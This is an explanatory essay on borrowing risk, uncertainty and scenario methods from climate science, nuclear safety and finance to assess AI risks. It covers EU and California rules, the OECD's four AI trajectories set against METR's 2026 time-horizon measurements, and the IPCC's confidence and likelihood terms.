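# Scenario and uncertainty frameworks for assessing AI risk

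## Risk, uncertainty and scenarios: the basic ideas

Scenario and uncertainty frameworks are methods for assessing dangers that nobody can reliably predict. Climate scientists, nuclear engineers, insurers, bank supervisors and economists each developed their own to decide such things as how high to build a sea wall or how much capital a bank should hold. Researchers and governments are now trying these methods on artificial intelligence, where the dangers under discussion range from AI-assisted cyberattacks to humans losing control of AI systems. Much of the difficulty arises because each method was developed for one kind of problem and assumes certain features of that problem.

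In most of these fields, risk means the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. The European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, defines it the same way, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing €10,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing €100 million both come to an expected loss of €100, and an insurer with enough capital might charge about the same for either. A small firm would see them very differently, since it could survive losing €10,000 but not €100 million. Assessors of rare disasters therefore tend to keep likelihood and severity separate, or to draw a curve showing how probable losses of each size are.

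### Four kinds of uncertainty

Severity can be hard to estimate, but likelihood is usually harder, because people can be uncertain in quite different ways. A couple planning an outdoor wedding will face all of these kinds of uncertainty.

Rain on the day is chance variation. Decades of weather records may show that it rains there on three June days in ten. Another decade of records would make that figure more precise, but it wouldn't show whether it will rain on the couple's Saturday. The uncertainty about whether the hired marquee leaks comes from lack of knowledge. The answer is already fixed, and someone could find it this afternoon with a garden hose.

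Risk analysts call chance variation "aleatory" uncertainty and lack of knowledge "epistemic" uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), a manual from the US nuclear regulator, divides epistemic uncertainty into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of an accident by splitting it into sequences of smaller events and combining their probabilities.) An engineer may not know how often a pump fails (parameter), whether the calculation describes the plant correctly (model), or whether the analysis has left something out (completeness).

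Whether the marriage will be happy is a different sort of question, because the relatives disagree about what makes marriages last, what odds to give this one, and what a good marriage is. This is called deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines it with the same three parts: experts or stakeholders do not know or cannot agree on the model of how things work, the probabilities, or how to value the outcomes.

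The value judgments in a risk assessment are easy to overlook because people in some fields settled them long ago. The nuclear guidance concentrates on the frequency of damage to the reactor core and the frequency of large early releases of radioactivity, and few people would dispute that both are bad. Nobody has settled these judgments for AI. For example, more data about chatbots will not settle whether a chatbot that quietly shifts the opinions of millions of voters is worse than a cyberattack that blacks out a city for a day.

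Then there is the event on nobody's list. Couples who married in Europe in April 2010 had planned for rain and late caterers, and a volcano in Iceland closed much of the continent's airspace while their guests were packing. Unimagined events are harms missing from an assessment because nobody has described them. They differ from harms that somebody has described but cannot put a probability on, such as a war between two particular countries. The gap is relative to the list, of course. Volcanologists knew about ash, and a couple with a volcanologist in the family might have thought of it, so asking more people helps up to a point. It cannot show that the list is finished. Part of the remedy that Drouin and colleagues give for completeness uncertainty is a programme of monitoring, feedback and corrective action, which means watching the plant and fixing what turns up. (Formal treatments that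 set aside some probability for unnamed causes also exist, and they belong with the discussion of insurance.)

A single AI question can involve all of these kinds of uncertainty. The number of criminal groups that will attempt a given attack next year depends partly on chance. A well-designed trial could largely establish whether a particular model would help them. The effect of cheap, capable attack tools on the balance between attackers and defenders over ten years is deeply uncertain, and some of the attacks may be of a type nobody has thought of. These distinctions matter when funding research, because more spending can greatly reduce uncertainty about the model's usefulness but would probably do rather little to reduce uncertainty about the ten-year balance.

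### Forecasts, exploratory scenarios and stress scenarios

People also describe the future for different purposes, and the descriptions can look alike on the page.

A forecast gives a best estimate of what will happen, preferably with a probability. It is useful for decisions that depend on how likely something is, such as what insurance premium to charge or whether to hire a marquee in case it rains.

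An exploratory scenario is an internally consistent description of how the future could unfold, offered without a claim that it will. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, describes scenarios in a workshop report as resting on coherent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change, and as "neither predictions nor forecasts". Their use is to show the implications of developments and actions. That suits somebody who must choose a plan now and wants it to do tolerably well in several different futures. Robert Lempert, who works on such decisions at RAND, contrasts two orders of analysis. In "predict then act", the analyst asks what future conditions will be, then which near-term decision is best, then how sensitive that decision is to the conditions. The alternative order begins with a proposed strategy, tests it against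 many conditions and uses the failures to look for a sturdier one. (Robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, set against planning for a single best-estimate future, is the developed form.)

A stress scenario is a severe case specified in advance to test whether an institution would survive it. Institutions use it to decide how much protection to hold, such as capital in a bank or spare generators in a hospital. The scenario has to be believable as well as severe, but its exact probability matters much less than in a forecast. The Bank of England's *Review of the analytical framework supporting financial policy* proposes tools for following such a case "through the system to real economy impacts", so that the test covers knock-on effects as well as the initial shock.

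The statement "AI systems will do most programming work by 2030" is a forecast if it is given a probability, such as 60%. It is an exploratory scenario if it is presented alongside another in which progress stalls, and a government could check its education policy against both. A finance ministry that assumes half of all programmers lose their jobs within a single year, and asks whether the unemployment fund would have enough money, has written a stress scenario. Confusing these types causes problems. Someone who reads an exploratory scenario as a forecast will look for a probability, find none, and either dismiss the scenario or supply a number of their own.

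Risk modellers also use "scenario" in a narrower sense, to mean one causal path from a hazard to a harm. For example, a criminal group uses a model to write malicious software, gets into a hospital's network and demands a ransom. This narrower sense matters most in the European rules on AI.

### Why AI developers need a method

Developers of the most capable models now have legal reasons to produce risk assessments. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice that sets out one way to comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety and security chapter the "clearest articulation to date" of how the EU expects these developers to test and secure their models. Following the code is optional, but the Act's underlying duties are binding. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these duties took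 effect on 2 August 2025, with the Commission to begin enforcing them a year later. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the strictest duties.

A company that signs the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) must identify the systemic risks of its model, including four compulsory ones: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it must write scenarios, model how the harm would come about, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. It may go ahead only if it then judges the risk acceptable, with a safety margin. The company must also forecast when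 it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached.

The Code requires both modelling and estimation to be "at least state-of-the-art", but gives little detail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, complain that the Code does not define state-of-the-art methods and add that the field has no consensus on them. The glossary in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the Code, does define the phrase, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". It also defines systemic risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise. Neither entry names a method, so the complaint seems to me fair in substance, though overstated.

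The Code also lets a company report an estimate as a word such as "moderate", a matrix of words, or ranges of percentages and euros. The tiers that mark how dangerous a model has become must be based on its capabilities, while using risk estimates to define them is optional. A company could therefore estimate a probability, as the Code requires, and give it very little weight in the decision.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The statute defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must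 involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Large developers must publish their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and summaries of their assessments, and must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

California's definition thus sets a numerical threshold for severity but describes likelihood with only two adjectives. It also requires the harm to come from a "single incident", so two thousand separate frauds of $1 million each would fall outside it, despite costing $2 billion in total. The European Code covers a wider range of harms and calls for a probability, but leaves developers to find a method for estimating it. The obvious place to look is a field that already estimates the probability of harm.

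### Four conditions for borrowing a method

A method from another field has a better chance of working on AI when four conditions hold:

1. People can list the harmful outcomes.
2. The relationships between causes and effects stay stable.
3. Analysts know how the parts depend on one another.
4. Outcomes come back to correct the estimates.

Jackson and colleagues give reasons to doubt all four for advanced AI. Their evidence is a literature review and a workshop with 22 experts, mostly about cyberattacks and weapons, so it amounts to informed opinion. But several members of the team build AI risk models and have little reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

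Analysts can feasibly list the outcomes when a machine has a fixed purpose. Nuclear engineers, for example, use fault trees to work backwards from core damage to the failures that would cause it. A general-purpose AI system has no fixed purpose to limit the outcomes, and nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Since an assessment adds up only the scenarios it contains, the workshop participants thought many current methods might be giving lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can still show which known danger is largest, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

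An insurer can use the last ten years' claims to price next year's fire insurance because the risk of house fires is stable. Most AI risk models describe one attack against one assumed defence at a single point in time, but real defenders patch their systems and attackers change tactics, sometimes within the same attack. Updating the models frequently would help, though the workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up.

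Dependence between events can greatly change a risk estimate. Suppose a cyberattack needs five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the attacker completes all five about 3% of the time (1 in 32). If a single underlying skill decides all five, the figure is 50%, even though the chance at each step is the same. The number of pairs to consider also grows quickly, from 10 among five quantities to 45 among ten, and most current models assume independence. Jackson and colleagues consider this assumption rarely justified because AI capabilities tend to rise together. For example, a model that is useful for writing malware is probably useful for hiding it too. For a chain of attack steps, ignoring this dependence underestimates the danger.

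Uncertainty about a failure rate can make the estimates for two parts dependent, even if the parts fail independently. Suppose two identical valves share a failure probability that is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is 10%, and squaring it gives a 1% chance that both fail. The correct answer is 1.81%, because if the higher figure is right, it applies to both valves. Nuclear analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and Drouin and colleagues discuss it in an appendix. In an AI assessment, uncertainty about a model's capability can affect the estimates for every step in the same way.

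Feedback is perhaps the hardest condition to do without. Modellers of flood risk can check their work against flood records. The AI catastrophes that worry regulators have not happened, near misses are poorly documented, and waiting for outcomes would defeat the purpose of assessing the risk. The European Commission text lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" among the things a safety margin might reflect, but catastrophic AI risk has hardly any such history. Modellers can still check whether a result changes greatly when one input changes, or whether the same factors rank highest when different experts supply the inputs. Those checks identify fragile models, but a model that passes them can still be wrong.

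The fields these methods come from do not meet every condition either. Reactor meltdowns, for example, are too rare to provide a useful record, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, so they get feedback on the parts if not on the whole reactor. How much a missing condition matters also depends on the decision. Somebody setting a limit on intolerable risk needs a defensible upper bound, while choosing which safeguard to fund first may require only a ranking, and two models can give very different estimates of annual damage but still rank the same safeguard first. Each of the nine attempts to apply a method to AI therefore has to be judged against the same four conditions, in light of the decision it was supposed to inform.

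## Climate scenarios and the OECD's four AI trajectories

Climate research has probably the best-developed system of exploratory scenarios in any field. It grew out of a division of labour between climate modellers, who study how the atmosphere and oceans behave, and demographers and economists, who study how many people there will be, how rich they will become and what fuels they will burn. The temperature in 2100 depends on all of these. One run of a large climate model can occupy a supercomputer for weeks or months, so modellers cannot do a run for every economic future. They also prefer not to wait years for economists to settle on a few.

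### Five societies and a measure of heat

The researchers split each scenario into two parts. Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) describe the greenhouse gases and other pollutants in the air up to 2100. Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe five ways society could develop without new climate policy. In SSP1 the world turns towards sustainability, and in SSP2 it roughly continues its historical trends. In SSP3 nations are rivals and growth is slow, in SSP4 the world is deeply unequal, and in SSP5 nearly everyone grows rich on fossil fuels. The five differ in how hard it would be to cut emissions and to adapt to a warmer climate. Both are hard in SSP3. In SSP5 cutting emissions is hard because so much of the economy runs on coal, oil and gas, but adapting is easier because there is plenty of money for measures such as sea walls.

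Economists pair a society with a concentration pathway by using an integrated assessment model, which links the economy and a physical system so that each affects the other. They feed in the population and income of one SSP and tighten climate policy, usually by raising a carbon price, until emissions fall to the target. The label SSP2-4.5 means the middle-of-the-road society with enough policy to reach the 4.5 level. Some pairings don't work. Modellers found no way to get the divided world of SSP3 down to 2.6, and only SSP5 produced enough emissions to reach 8.5 without climate policy.

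Those numbers are levels of radiative forcing, measured in watts per square metre. Radiative forcing is the change since pre-industrial times in the balance between the energy reaching the Earth from the Sun and the energy leaving it. For carbon dioxide, a standard approximation is 5.35 × ln(C/C₀), where C₀ is the pre-industrial concentration (about 278 parts per million) and C is the new one. Doubling the concentration gives 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. Methane and other greenhouse gases add to the total, and particles that reflect sunlight reduce it.

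Forcing works as a shared variable because economists can calculate it and climate modellers can start from it. An economist needs only a fairly simple carbon-cycle model to convert emissions into concentrations and then into forcing. A climate modeller starting from those concentrations does not need to know whether twelve billion poor people or seven billion rich ones emitted the gases. A watt of forcing also has nearly the same effect on global temperature whichever gas causes it and in whichever decade, and long-run warming is roughly proportional to total forcing. The two groups could therefore work in parallel, and the climate modellers started on the RCPs before the SSPs were ready. The separation is imperfect because two futures with the same forcing can have different amounts of soot and forest, which alters regional rainfall, but it works well for global temperature.

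An AI counterpart would need the same properties. People who study chips, money and research would have to be able to calculate it, and people who study jobs or cyberattacks would have to be able to use it as a starting point. A unit of it would also have to mean the same thing in 2030 as in 2025. The obvious candidates are computing power and time horizon. Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

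### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Neither the RCPs nor the SSPs come with probabilities, and climate researchers have argued about this for a quarter of a century. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios and declined to say which were more likely. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected the next year, in *What is "dangerous" climate change?*, that policymakers need to know how likely a bad outcome is, and that if experts don't give probabilities, less knowledgeable readers will make up their own. Two of the scenarios' developers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that probability in the natural sciences rests on repeated measurement, which is impossible for the next century of human choices. The IPCC has largely kept to their position, attaching graded terms for confidence and likelihood to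 many physical findings but not to emissions scenarios.

Another reason for refusing to assign probabilities is that emissions depend on policy, and the people reading the scenarios make policy. An adviser who tells governments that high emissions have a 70% chance is partly forecasting what those governments will do after hearing the advice.

The use of RCP8.5 lends some support to Schneider's argument. Its designers put it near the top of the published range for a world without climate policy. But it came closest of the four original pathways to describing such a world, and its strong warming made effects on crops or floods easier to detect. Hundreds of studies adopted it, and many called it "business as usual", treating it as highly probable although nobody had estimated its probability. Hausfather and Peters (2020), in *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading*, pointed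 out that it requires coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, and asked researchers to stop presenting it as the likely result of taking no further climate action.

Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy (2020) defended RCP8.5 in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that its total emissions since 2005 matched the historical record to within about 1%, and they thought it useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Their finding reasonably supports using RCP8.5 as a guide to 2050, but it gives little support to studies that use it to describe 2100, because the pathways diverge most in the later decades, when RCP8.5 assumes coal use will expand. The IPCC's 2021 report described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, but noted that carbon-cycle feedbacks could still produce high concentrations from somewhat lower emissions.

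Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues have narrowed the range of emissions scenarios for the next round of climate modelling. They treat the emissions in SSP5-8.5 as having become implausible, given cheaper renewables, existing climate policy and recent emissions. The new high scenario has lower emissions than SSP5-8.5 and represents how far emissions could rise if countries abandoned some of their climate policies. The range also shrank at the bottom, because emissions in the 2020s have already exceeded many of the old low pathways. Calling a scenario implausible is a judgment about probability, so the modellers judge probability when they choose the ends of the range, even if they assign no probabilities to the scenarios within it.

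Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios for AI in the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*: progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They assign no probabilities to the scenarios because they consider AI's future too uncertain. They think the evidence cannot rule out any of the four, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict the pace of progress.

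The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, instead asked experts to forecast which scenario would best match events. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, launched in 2025, gave them descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it does years of research in days and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Institute asked what share of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each description as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The Institute can score these forecasts against the panel's actual choices in 2030. However, the 23% is only approximately a probability, since someone certain that half the panel will choose the rapid scenario would answer 50%.

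A probability like 23% can change a decision. Suppose a government could spend €1 billion now on a retraining system that would save €10 billion if progress is rapid and nothing otherwise. At a 23% chance of rapid progress, the expected saving is €2.3 billion and the system is worth building, while at 5% the expected saving is €0.5 billion, which is less than the system costs. The break-even point is 10%, so people who distrust the 23% estimate could ask only whether the chance is above or below 10%. Many experts who would refuse to give a precise probability could answer that.

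The case for refusing to assign probabilities also seems weaker for AI capabilities than for emissions. Most of the governments that the OECD advises have little influence over how fast laboratories in California or Hangzhou improve their models, so for them a probability of rapid progress would mostly be a forecast of what others will do. The United States is an exception because it can restrict chips or regulate the laboratories directly. The OECD's labels also invite the same misreading as RCP8.5, since a busy reader will probably take the scenario called "Progress Continues" for the default of the four.

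Probabilities also let people discover that they were wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, predicted that the best time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. By March she thought 24 hours was far too low and guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Because she had published a distribution, anyone can see how large her revision was. If a set of scenarios is described only as plausible, people can't discover an error in this way unless the measurements fall outside the whole range.

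### How the OECD built its four trajectories

Hobbs and colleagues used published research, expert interviews and information up to October 2025. They describe each scenario on nine five-point scales, from language and creativity to robotic intelligence, where 5 means human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every scale. Each main scenario has two variants, such as "Forgetful AI", which still learns poorly from experience, and "Digital Only AI". The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* briefly summarises the work and notes that it also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026.

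The OECD's four scenarios resemble the RCPs without the SSPs. They describe what AI can do and roughly how much human supervision it needs. The OECD paper mentions regulation, investment and geopolitics as things that could speed AI up or slow it down, but it does not describe contrasting societies in which equally capable AI arrives. The UK government's scenarios for 2030 do this to some extent. An education ministry can learn from the OECD paper that AI might do a month's professional work by 2030, but would still have to imagine who owns the systems and whether the public trusts them.

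An annex turns the scenarios into curves of time horizon. The OECD took the long-run trend for software engineering, a doubling every seven months, and bent it:

- Stalls: the horizon levels off at double its current value.
- Slows: each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before.
- Continues: each doubling takes seven months.
- Accelerates: each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

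This calculation starts from OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, which the annex gives a horizon of 217 minutes at 50% success. If the first doubling takes seven months in every case, *n* doublings take 7*n* months when progress continues. When progress slows, they take 7 × (1.3ⁿ − 1)/0.3 months, so the second doubling takes 9.1 months and the third takes 11.8. When progress accelerates, they take 70 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months, so the second doubling takes 6.3 months and the third takes 5.7. The results, counting from August 2025, are as follows.

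| Scenario | December 2026 | Mid-2030 | Reaches one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 7 hours | 7 hours | never |
| Slows | 14 hours | 98 hours | early 2038 |
| Continues | 18 hours | over one month | early 2030 |
| Accelerates | 20 hours | over one month | late 2028 |

The four curves are nearly identical for most of the first year. All are at about six and a half hours in February 2026, and the slow and fast ones still differ by less than half in December. A government could not have used measurements from early 2026 to determine which curve it was on. By 2030 the gap between the stalled and accelerating curves is very large, so the scenarios are most useful for decisions whose results are hardest to check soon.

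On the accelerating curve, each doubling takes nine-tenths as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months and the horizon becomes infinite in mid-2031. The OECD avoids this by cutting every curve off at a horizon of one month, beyond which it assumes that time horizon stops being a useful indicator. It counts every hour of a calendar month, or 43,830 minutes. But METR measures human times in hours of work, and a person working full time does only about 10,000 minutes a month. On that basis, AI would reach a month-long task about two doublings sooner, or some 15 months earlier if progress continues.

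The authors call the assumed 10% speedup per doubling "relatively arbitrary", and the results depend heavily on it. If each doubling came 30% faster than the last, the accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3% it would arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. Those dates fit a scenario about 20 doublings away, which is a roughly millionfold increase. Starting from the 26 minutes that the OECD gives for GPT-5 at 80% success, that would mean a task length of about fifty years. The dates therefore appear to depend on extending the trend far past one month, the point at which the authors stop trusting the measure. This makes the 2030 date for the accelerated scenario very uncertain, though the authors call the projections illustrative and relied more on literature and interviews.

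The 217-minute figure seems to be a misreading of "2h17", which is 137 minutes. A table in the same annex gives 137 minutes for the best system on software engineering, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation publishes its estimates, puts GPT-5 at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR later changed its set of tasks and re-estimated GPT-5 at 214 minutes, so 217 is, by coincidence, a reasonable starting point for curves to compare with METR's 2026 results.

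### What METR measured in 2026

METR gives AI systems a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and estimates how long a skilled person needs for each, mostly by paying professionals to try them. It then fits a curve to each system's results, in which the chance of success is σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)). Here *t* is the human time for the task, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is called the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

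A five-hour horizon means that a system succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person five hours, not that it can work alone for five hours (METR, 2026). It usually finishes such tasks much faster than a person would. The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes.

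Opus 4.6's 12 hours is nearly double the 6.5 hours that the OECD's fastest curve gives for February 2026. That curve doesn't reach 12 hours until late July. It starts accelerating with the second doubling, and starting with the first would raise the February figure only to about seven hours. At the 80% success rate used in the OECD's own chart, the OECD's figure of 26 minutes for GPT-5 would have grown to about 47 minutes by February, so Opus 4.6 is ahead on that measure too.

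METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, on 8 May 2026 and warned in the same update that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The timing suggests that the new model had reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. The OECD's fastest curve was at about nine hours in May and does not reach 16 until October, so any model that reached METR's 16-hour limit in the spring was well above all four scenarios.

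But the error ranges are very wide. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes the OECD's figure of 6.5 hours. GPT-5's revised estimate ranges from 117 to 480 minutes, and curves starting from 480 minutes would pass 14 hours in February 2026, above the central estimate for Opus 4.6. Both models attempted many of the same tasks, so their estimates must share some errors, and the ratio between them is probably more certain than either estimate.

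Time horizon estimates depend heavily on a few long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Changing the tasks raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although the models themselves were unchanged.

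The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter; the 12-hour figure includes this correction. Leaving out the public tasks, which a developer could in principle have trained on, lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and the drop comes almost entirely from a handful of tasks about optimising machine-learning code, at which the model is unusually good. A further rough adjustment for errors in the human times lowers the figure to 5 hours and 20 minutes, just below the OECD's curves.

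The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is clearly above the fastest trajectory, but one estimate can't establish that progress has left the OECD's range. The speed of doubling is better evidence. METR found that since 2023 the horizon had doubled every 131 days (4.3 months), with a range of 107 to 161 days. Even 161 days is well short of seven months. The OECD's accelerating curve doesn't reach a doubling time of 4.3 months until its sixth doubling, which begins around the end of 2027. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports this. Carrying the uncertainty in human times through the calculation changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation tried, though a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

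The OECD's range of scenarios therefore looks too low mostly because of its baseline. The seven-month doubling time is an average over 2019 to 2025, and progress had already sped up by the end of that period. Applying the 131-day doubling time to GPT-5's 217 minutes gives about nine and a half hours for February 2026, much closer to the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6. If the scenarios had used the recent pace for "continues" and the long-run pace for "slows", Opus 4.6 would still have been above their range, but by about a quarter, which is small compared with METR's error ranges.

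A faster baseline would also have missed some of what matters, because progress has been uneven. METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says in the rest of its title that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where success depends on judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

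### Compute or time horizon as the shared variable

Computing power would suit the people on the supply side because engineers can count it, companies budget for it, and its limits are physical things such as power stations and chip factories. Hobbs and colleagues report that the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, and that a training run with 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 looks feasible by 2030.

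Compute is an unstable measure of AI capability, because the amount needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continued for five years, a training run in 2030 would match the performance of one about 180 times larger in 2025. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations for presuming systemic risk would then cover models of very different ability in different years. Training compute also leaves out the compute a model uses while answering, which developers have been increasing so that models can reason for longer. In the climate framework, compute corresponds more to emissions than to forcing. Carbon-cycle models link those two, but AI has no reasonably stable rule for converting compute into an effect.

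Time horizon is closer to AI's effects. An economist can ask which jobs consist of tasks shorter than a day, and a security analyst can ask how long an expert takes to break into a network. But nobody can confidently calculate time horizon from chips and money, so the OECD extrapolated it by date. Equal proportional increases in time horizon are also not equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

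The measure may stop making sense on long tasks for another reason. Cotra observes that one person has to do a one-hour debugging job in one piece, but a team can split a month-long software project into parts. If most long projects consist of shorter ones, a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of almost any size, given good enough coordination. She doubts this would work completely, since splitting up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

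The most serious problem is that a system's time horizon varies with the type of task. The OECD's table gives 741 minutes for science questions and 2.5 minutes for navigating the web, with doubling times ranging from 2.5 to 20 months. Estimates vary even within machine learning. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies the method to a different set of machine-learning problems, puts Opus 4.6 at 37.7 hours, three times METR's figure, and GPT-5 at 14.5 hours, about four times METR's figure. Its doubling time of 4.8 months is close to METR's recent one, which again suggests that the trend is more robust than the level.

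Time horizons measured on real work can be much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and technology investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with data from OpenAI and Google on research tasks inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam chose the comparison to argue against forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but a gap in this direction is unsurprising. METR itself warns that its tasks have clearer instructions than most paid work and are scored automatically, and that AI systems do worse on messier tasks.

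For scenarios about software alone, time horizon is still the better choice if everyone uses the same tasks and success rate. It can't yet serve as a shared measure across fields, as radiative forcing does in climate scenarios. If a labour economist and a cybersecurity analyst both assume "a 12-hour horizon in 2026", one may be picturing office work with vague instructions and the other a self-contained hacking exercise. An AI system that fits one description might be years away from fitting the other. A short list of horizons for different kinds of work, each with its own trend, would be clumsier than a single number, but researchers using it would have to state which system they meant.

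## The climate panel's confidence scale and the AI safety reports

The IPCC attaches graded terms to its findings so that ministers can tell firm results from tentative ones. Hundreds of scientists write each report, and for a long time they did not grade in the same way. In the 2007 report, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), the group on physical science mostly gave likelihoods, the group on impacts mixed likelihood with confidence, and the group on cutting emissions used a separate qualitative approach. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave all three groups one set of rules. Any report on AI with a hundred contributors also has to get them to grade findings in the same way.

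### Confidence and likelihood

Confidence describes how well founded a finding is. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Several independent lines of good evidence pointing the same way would usually count as robust. Authors then rate agreement as low, medium or high. The two ratings place the finding in a grid of nine cells, which authors use to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this choice, so two teams could give the same cell different levels, though confidence should generally rise with both evidence and agreement. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report only those two ratings, without a confidence level.

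Likelihood is a probability put into words, and each word has a fixed range:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (above 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%). The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 97% chance is likely, very likely and extremely likely, and the boundaries are deliberately fuzzy. "About as likely as not" means a probability near one half, and authors may not use it to mean that they don't know. If they can defend a numerical range, such as 90–95%, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they give it instead of one of these terms.

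What authors report depends on what they know. If they can't tell whether a quantity would rise or fall, they rate the evidence and agreement, explain what the direction depends on, and assign no confidence level. If they know the direction or the rough size, they add a confidence level where possible. They use the likelihood scale only when they can support a probability.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, so they suggest that each member write down an assessment before the group discusses it. The chapter must then include a "traceable account" of the evidence and agreement behind each important finding. A reader who disagrees with "medium confidence" can look up and dispute the basis for that rating.

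### How readers interpret the words

Readers don't always follow the official definition of a term like "very likely". David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers what probabilities such terms conveyed in sentences from the 2007 report (*Improving communication of uncertainty in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, 2009). The answers often fell outside the official ranges, even among people who had the definitions in front of them.

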